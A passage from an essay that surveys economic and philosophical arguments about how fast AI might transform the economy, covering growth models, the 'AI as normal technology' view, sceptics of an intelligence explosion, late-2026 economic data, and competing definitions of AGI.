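Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. They base the speed of this loop on past automation, which they measured by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and when machines took over each one. They call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950.

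If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth in Jones and Tonetti's main case rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still run kindergarten classes and care for confused patients at night for decades. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

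In the slower simulation, growth rises in almost the same way for 75 years whether or not machines eventually automate the whole economy. Modest growth figures are therefore weak evidence that AI will never cause explosive growth.

The simulation results are preliminary. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that the fastest scenario in a later version reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor still expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. The assumed pace of automation is the main weakness of the simulations as an argument against a fast takeoff. Like Kurzweil's curve, both forecasts base their pace on machines that people designed.

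### Faster growth in the past

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, also expected machine intelligence to speed up the economy as a whole. He based this on estimates of world output over two million years. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, written in 1998 and revised in 2000, he found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit the estimates well. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming. Under industry, it doubled every 15 years, by his 1998 estimate.

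In each period, output grew a few hundredfold, roughly a hundred times faster than in the period before. Hanson asked what would happen if the pattern continued. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by a hundred gives about eight weeks. His 1998 announcement of the work suggested one month to four years, starting within about fifty years. The 2000 version suggested a doubling time of days, starting within a century, though he thought the evidence for this was weak.

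The historical evidence is weak, because three periods contain only two changes of speed. The early figures are also very uncertain. One modeller, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might not improve on an informal argument. Open Philanthropy has also explored reading the same history as one curve, without separate periods, on which a bigger economy tends to double faster.

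The more recent data at least show that economic growth can accelerate and that the acceleration can stop. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists the successive doublings of world output. The one that ended in the year 1000 took a millennium, the one that ended in 1860 took a century, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15 years, but the next took 20 years.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

A common explanation for this pattern is population growth. For most of history, a richer world could feed more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer still. This feedback loop weakened in the twentieth century, when richer countries began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restore it, because an economy can build more AI workers whenever it can afford them.

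Explosive growth here means growth of at least 30% a year. Suppose the economy doubles its factories, equipment and AI workers, and output doubles as a result. If spending on research doubles too, technology eventually improves by about 25%, even after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Output is then 2.5 times its original level, which pays for more than another doubling of inputs, so growth accelerates. Growth still accelerates if doubling the physical inputs raises output by only a little more than 60%.

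They next argue that growth could speed up without better technology. From an estimate of the brain's computing power and 2023 chip prices, they calculate that an AI equivalent to one worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year just by adding AI workers. The result depends heavily on the cost, since at $150,000 per worker the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, but the $15,000 excludes the cost of robots.

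They also point out that a one-time gain can cause explosive growth while it lasts. At 30% a year, output rises tenfold in just under nine years and a hundredfold in about seventeen and a half. So the weak-link example limits how far an explosion can go but doesn't rule one out. Whether growth reaches 30% depends on how quickly the automation happens.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to this argument. One they found more compelling is that some tasks, especially physical ones, might take far longer to automate than others. If a ten-thousandfold increase in output were spread evenly over 80 years, growth would not be explosive. They answered that thirty or forty years seemed like the slowest plausible transition, and that automating the last tasks raises output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers can move freely to the remaining tasks,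 automating 90% of tasks raises output to 100 times its original level, and automating another 5% raises it to 400 times. Even a steady rate of automation would therefore produce very fast growth near the end.

Land and energy could also limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that there is room for output to grow about a hundredfold even without more efficient use of either. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Factories and equipment take time to build, though China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%.

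Governments could restrict AI, but they would have to do so almost everywhere and for decades. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers got the workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Britain had given up the policy by the 1840s. This example is a weaker guide to AI than it seems, because spinning machines did not need huge data centres.

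Another objection is that AI might be too unreliable to work without human supervision. In the economic model, the need for supervision has the same effect as leaving tasks unautomated. If people still had to do a quarter of the tasks and σ were about a third, output could rise at most eightfold, and growth could stay below 30% throughout a slow transition. Erdil and Besiroglu thought each of these obstacles was unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. Several of them depend on σ, so if one turns out to be serious, others probably will too. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

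*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, combines several of these arguments in one simulation. It models how compute produces more capable AI, which tasks that AI can automate, and how the economy grows. Its main addition is how it treats investment. Davidson's 2023 model uses a fixed schedule for how investors respond to automation, whereas investment in *GATE* depends on the rest of the simulated economy, and adjustment costs make very rapid expansion expensive. Users can change the assumptions in a public version and see how growth changes.

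This makes *GATE* useful for showing which assumptions matter, but less useful as a forecast. One of Epoch AI's researchers notes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that it has more than forty parameters, and many of their values are not well known. A speaker on the group's podcast, *AI in 2040*, joked that they would seem insane to economists for saying that growth could reach 10% a year by 2035, and to AI people for saying it would reach only 10%.

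### Whether AI research needs the rest of the economy

Erdil also disputes how much research contributes to growth. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* summarizes their evidence as showing that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of the growth in output per worker. On this view, an AI that could do only research would not provide most of what makes economies grow.

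The weak-link argument is a good one about world output, but an intelligence explosion doesn't need output to rise. The argument applies to any process with several necessary steps, but the steps differ. World output depends on kindergartens, wiring and patient care, while training a better model on existing chips depends on writing code, choosing data, and designing and running experiments. If AI can do all of these, it can keep building better models even while other tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

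Patel makes a similar reply in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but he thinks AI research offers many measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a new video game. He also thinks better learning methods help in many fields at once. He imagines AI researchers making as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

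His reply would fail if each improvement needed new data from doctors, managers or mechanics. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested part of this by comparing public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with network designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This supports Patel on pretraining, but it provides little evidence about skills that nobody has written down, such as a mechanic's.

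A stronger answer from Erdil's side is that AI research is itself limited by the supply of chips for experiments. If that limit is tight, the loop of AI improving AI has to include chip factories and power stations, and with them much of the physical economy.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65% for the loop through better chip designs and 80% for the loop through making more chips. These odds assume that AI has already automated the research. Erdil's 10–20% also requires that automation to happen within three years, so he could accept Forethought's 50% without changing his forecast.

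Growth in the rest of the economy could also accelerate before AI has automated most of it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research that make one another more productive, while higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Weak links don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, which bases its pace of automation on the history of the computer industry, takes about forty years to reach the same point.

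In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to world output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

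## The view that AI will spread like earlier technologies

The economists who stress weak links still allow for explosive growth once machines do nearly everything, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a fast takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They expect profound effects, but they call AI "normal" because people and organizations have to learn to use it, which takes a long time however good the models get.

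### Why better models aren't enough

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into stages, each with its own speed limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan also matches each stage to the evidence that can be used to measure it.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software | What limits the speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
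| Methods | Principles of electromagnetism | Language models | Chips, money, new ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Reliability, unwritten knowledge | Trials with real users |
| Early adoption | Electric power in old factories | Programmers trying out agents | Habits and skills | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Factories laid out for assembly lines | Perhaps custom software for every team | Organizations, laws, institutions | Economic statistics |

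People often use evidence about one stage to judge another. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this is weak evidence about legal practice, because much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer that an exam could test.

A product can take far longer to develop than the method behind it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets them onto more roads, where they collect data that improves their driving further. That loop took more than two decades because developers had to make each round safe before they could expand to the next. In many professions, much of what people know has never been written down, so developers may have to repeat the process in every field and sometimes in every company.

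Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

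Adoption figures can also mislead. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5–3.5% of work hours involved it. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that an hour of work with AI is 25% more productive. Even if AI use spread to half of all work hours over a decade, a 25% gain in those hours would raise productivity by 12.5%, or about 1.2% a year. The tools have improved a lot since 2024, so 25% is probably too low now.

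Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

Electricity is their main example of slow adaptation. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. Factories had been built around one large steam engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only swapped steam for electricity gained little. The large gains came when owners reorganized factories around the production line, with power wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

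The electrification of factories shows how long adaptation can take, but AI can help with its own adoption in ways electricity could not. It can write the software that connects it to a company's other systems and help plan the reorganization. This is a reason to expect adoption to take less than 40 years, although AI can't do much about a regulator's timetable or a dispute between departments.

### People with tools

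Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. They think that people owe their power much more to knowledge and tools than to biology, and that AI is another such tool, so AI working alone should be compared with people working with AI. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already near the limit of what is possible at both.

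These predictions are useful because they could turn out wrong. The general argument is less convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few important jobs depend as much on speed of calculation. If designing AI systems turned out to be one of those jobs, people would add little to what their tools did alone.

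### What they have revised in 2026

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They thought that even if someone achieved it, it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better design can't remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

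By July 2026 this concession had become part of the main argument. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. Narayanan now called self-improvement achievable in the lab, but he denied that it would automatically produce humanlike AI, rapid economic change or superintelligence, and treated all four as separate developments. On some definitions, an AI that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work would count as improving itself, without replacing the creativity of the world's AI researchers.

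Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) went a little further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and are founding a research organization that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They still think that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society transforms. So they now disagree with the AI Futures Project less about what AI can do in a laboratory and more about its consequences.

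In his keynote, Narayanan used software engineering as a test case, since programmers adopted AI agents early. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job, and the rest was deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI wrote and debugged the code instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would do 1.5 times as much work.

His team also found that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. If an agent that completes 70% of tasks succeeds on the same 70% every time, a company can safely give it those tasks, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check everything. Across about two years of models from three companies, accuracy rose sharply while the team's measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

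The evidence on jobs is more mixed. In the keynote, Narayanan said that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable although machine translation had nearly matched their work a decade earlier. The 2025 essay, however, had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. The journalist Thompson points to radiologists, whose employment and wages are still rising despite predictions that AI would replace them. Both examples show that employment can stay steady or grow for years after AI learns a job's central task, but not what happens once AI can do the whole job.

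### Thorstad's burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue that an intelligence explosion in the laboratory would matter less than people think, while the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there is little reason to expect one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively.

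The hypothesis Thorstad attacks requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, that increase takes less than eighteen months. Because such growth is so unusual, Thorstad gives it a low initial probability and thinks its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence. He doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

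Thorstad then gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. The most important is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved over forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the remaining ideas are harder for any researcher to find.

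This is a strong reason to expect each improvement to take more work. But chips kept improving throughout those decades because companies kept adding researchers and money. An intelligence explosion would add AI researchers too, but much faster, so the outcome depends on whether their numbers and skill grow faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's examples can't show whether they would, because people did the research in all of them.

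He also expects bottlenecks, because the weak-link argument applies to the parts of an algorithm as well as to the tasks in an economy. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

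The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because the standard rating scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains the same number of points each year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. This is Chalmers's measurement problem again. Anyone who claims that intelligence will explode, or that it grows linearly, has to say on what scale.

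The appropriate burden of proof also depends on which history one starts from. *Making AI Inevitable*, by two political scientists (Fisher and Severini, 2025), argues that the dispute is largely about how to read the history of technology, and that the burden falls most heavily on people who call a transformation inevitable. One of its examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction in the early 1900s and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But Hanson's long-run data contain two enormous accelerations, so a third looks less extraordinary against ten thousand years of history than against the last century alone.

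Thorstad's argument works best against the extreme version of the hypothesis. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a short way beyond current knowledge. Building a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might require no more than that, and predicting one requires much less evidence than predicting a thousandfold gain in intelligence. Measurements showing that AI speeds up research would be evidence that the loop has started, but not that it can continue for long.

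### Chollet's argument from surroundings

Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine reasoning, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which describes the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. In his view, most human intelligence is outside the brain, in our civilization, and our surroundings currently limit what we can achieve more than our brains do. He concludes that a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more.

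Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves. In the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says this doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His example is science, which he thinks has advanced at a roughly constant rate even though people have put exponentially growing resources into it.

Chollet mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky called that idea "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee" in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The comparison has some force, because a chimpanzee brought up in a human home still doesn't learn engineering, so the brain must matter a great deal as well as the surroundings.

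Chollet's argument about culture also looks weaker for AI than it did in 2017. Language models begin with much of what people have written, and a company can copy an improved model onto all of its chips at once. A lone human genius has neither advantage. His argument about bottlenecks has held up better, because an AI doing research still needs chips and experiments, however clever it is.

### What a careful sceptic can still hold

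The philosopher Dan Williams separates scepticism about an explosion from scepticism about AI itself, though the two used to go together. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (22 November 2026), he defends what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on anything a machine could never copy.

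Such a sceptic can still doubt three things: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly accelerate it, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at virtually everything, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. Williams shares these doubts, partly because predictions of enormous change rarely come true. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments only show that AI will develop in the same direction more slowly, more unevenly and less dramatically than proponents of the fast scenario expect. He finds none of these arguments conclusive, so he thinks governments and the public should take that scenario seriously even if they doubt it.

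### The economy in late 2026

Economic statistics so far fit slow diffusion fairly well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly uses evidence up to June, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs and productivity looked small.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the construction of data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. The effect is small because most of the investment is spent on imports, which don't add to GDP.

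This estimate measures how much AI spending has added to demand. It excludes any productivity gains from using AI, so it isn't evidence that AI is useless or that firms are slow to adopt it. It also isn't evidence about progress in AI labs, because imported chips train models as well as domestic ones do.

Investment in AI is far from ordinary. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects spending of about 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Companies could cancel much of this spending, but the projection does mean that a small contribution to GDP can accompany a very large increase in computing power.

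Productivity is a better measure of what AI does for its users. Productivity growth has picked up recently, but Carollo and colleagues think this probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Furman thinks a small gain from AI has begun, though the signs are "debatable and not large". If AI were already transforming ordinary work, the gain should be easier to see, but other year-to-year changes in productivity could easily hide a contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point.

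In Davidson's 2023 simulations of AI takeoff, world output grows by about 9% a year five years before AI can do all cognitive work. Nothing in the US statistics resembles that. Anyone who expects full automation before 2030 therefore has to believe that AI's abilities are well ahead of its use in the economy, or soon will be. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that AI's abilities are already well ahead of its use.

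Employment is harder to interpret, and Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects on it. If firms were starting to replace people with AI, one might expect hiring to fall, because leaving a post empty is easier than firing someone. But firms also hire less when interest rates rise or business is bad. Layoffs are ambiguous too. In every case Narayanan's team examined, the company was under financial pressure, and he thinks blaming AI was simply more convenient. Comparing jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it can't, firm by firm, would give much better evidence than total employment.

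### Slow adoption outside, fast research inside

The main reply to the diffusion argument is that AI companies don't have to wait for others to adopt their models. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, reads it as claiming that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely adopted the previous one. If that were true, slow adoption would also slow improvements in the models. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, without a hospital's permission or a new labour law, and its staff are unusually keen to change how they work. The comparison with electricity fails here because power companies couldn't use their generators to design better ones.

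Patel gives two precedents for his claim that better learning methods help in many fields at once. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. He says GPT-6 can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades but can't edit his videos. He adds that it is still better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. A company could therefore build a much more capable model while most firms were still working out how to use the previous one.

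Slow effects today would not rule out a fast transition later. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. This objection is fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project would both have predicted something like the 2026 statistics.

Narayanan answers that much of what people hope for from superintelligence depends on the outside world. Testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and a cleverer AI can't compute the results. This is a good argument about medicine and most other benefits that depend on physical tests or public consent, but it doesn't apply to every use of AI. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organizations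 adopt AI.

Slow adoption could still hold back the laboratories by reducing their funding. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that five of the largest technology companies will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. The companies increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors, who expect customers to pay for the computing power eventually. If those customers take decades to reorganize around AI, the money could run out before the models are good enough to do AI research.

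## What counts as general AI, and whether it has arrived

Forecasters who give different dates for general AI often mean different things by the term. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and journal on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

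Whether general AI has arrived depends on the definition. The strongest models of late 2026 meet the ISO standard's definition, which requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks. They don't meet the strictest definitions, and the measurements needed to apply several others don't exist.

### Achieving goals in any environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

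Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- **π** is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- **μ** is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It includes a goal, because it determines which actions earn rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give out a limited total reward.
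- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, and each extra bit halves the weight.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns a reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simplest and 0.8 in each of the others scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.225. The specialist scores higher, which is odd for a measure of general ability.

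*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection to the full formula. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that need programs of 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need longer ones. K also depends on the programming language, so two researchers who choose different languages could rank the same agents differently.

No program can compute K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concludes that the measure is unsuitable for testing real systems directly. Legg and Hutter's formula also has no threshold above which a system becomes general. It defines intelligence precisely without using humans as the standard, but it can't be used to determine whether Astra is AGI.

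### Learning new skills efficiently

In 2019, Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because with enough training data developers can train a system to be skilled at almost any known task, as they did with chess and Go. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) summarizes his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills at new tasks. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

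ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to explore unfamiliar game worlds and work out the rules and the goal for itself. Members of the public can solve all of the games.

Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with notes alone. But human players don't lose their train of thought between moves, so the higher score seems at least as fair a comparison. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

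This was a large jump from OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese news report. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The test also starts counting only when the game starts, so it leaves out the enormous amount of material Astra trained on beforehand, although Chollet's complaint was that training data can stand in for intelligence. And a system doesn't have to be general to do well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team in an ARC-AGI-3 contest, whose results came out in December, scored 72.56% with software that can run offline.

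So Astra meets Chollet's standard in one small domain. Nobody has shown that it could learn a trade, or learn to manage a team, with as little practice as a person needs.

### Matching people

Other definitions compare AI directly with people. *Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, is a grid with performance along one side and generality along the other. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance falls into one of five levels:

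| Level | What a general system must do |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Roughly match an unskilled person |
| Competent | Reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most tasks |
| Expert | Reach the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | Reach the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Outperform everyone |

The tasks used to judge generality are non-physical and include learning new skills. AlphaGo performs at the virtuoso level but is narrow. Systems from around 2024 reached only the emerging level of AGI, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

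A system's rating can depend heavily on what "most" means. A system that scores at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 20th on the rest is a virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but isn't even competent if it means at least 90. Today's models are uneven in roughly this way, so the ambiguity affects how they are classified. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticized the grid for treating generality as a yes-or-no property. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

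Astra's published scores aren't enough to place it on the grid. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Converting these scores into percentiles would require giving the same tasks to skilled adults. Google DeepMind has since proposed a more detailed framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), partly because existing efforts lack good comparisons with human performance. A rating of "Competent" seems plausible for the best models of late 2026, but it's a guess.

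Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, offered a way to keep score. They count an AI as general if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which scores on human ability tests rise and fall together. It gives ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

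| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, plans, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
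| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts and ideas without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

To count as AGI, an AI has to score 100% on the test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. That is a high bar. They say it describes someone who has mastered every area the test covers, and many people with degrees haven't. But the test leaves out physical skills and specialist job knowledge, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to replace an electrician or a surgeon.

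This approach prevents a developer from picking a favourable subset of abilities afterwards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as an advantage, but notes that the definition doesn't make clear whether an AI passes if it performs only when prompted.

The equal weights are harder to defend. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should get nine points towards AGI for being fast. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The total is an ordinary average, so strengths can make up for a missing ability. If the total were instead calculated by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, a single zero would make it zero, and GPT-5 would score no better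 than GPT-4.

The choice of tests can matter as much as how they are weighted. In September, Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks put Astra clearly ahead of every other model, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Newer models would surely score higher on reasoning, but weak long-term memory storage probably still keeps them below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and searchable databases as workarounds that hide a model's inability to learn from experience. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 look like another such workaround, though a more lenient grader might object that people keep notes too.

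### Economic value and fixed checklists

In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Under OpenAI's definition, a change in the labour market could make a system AGI even if its software stayed the same.

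The charter's definition also leaves open whether physical work counts. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive labour at roughly a third of the economy, and Davidson puts all labour at about half of world output. If both figures are about right, cognitive work makes up two thirds of the value of all work. An AI that couldn't do physical work would then have to outperform people at three quarters of cognitive work to reach half of all work by value. If physical work doesn't count, it would have to outperform them at only half of cognitive work.

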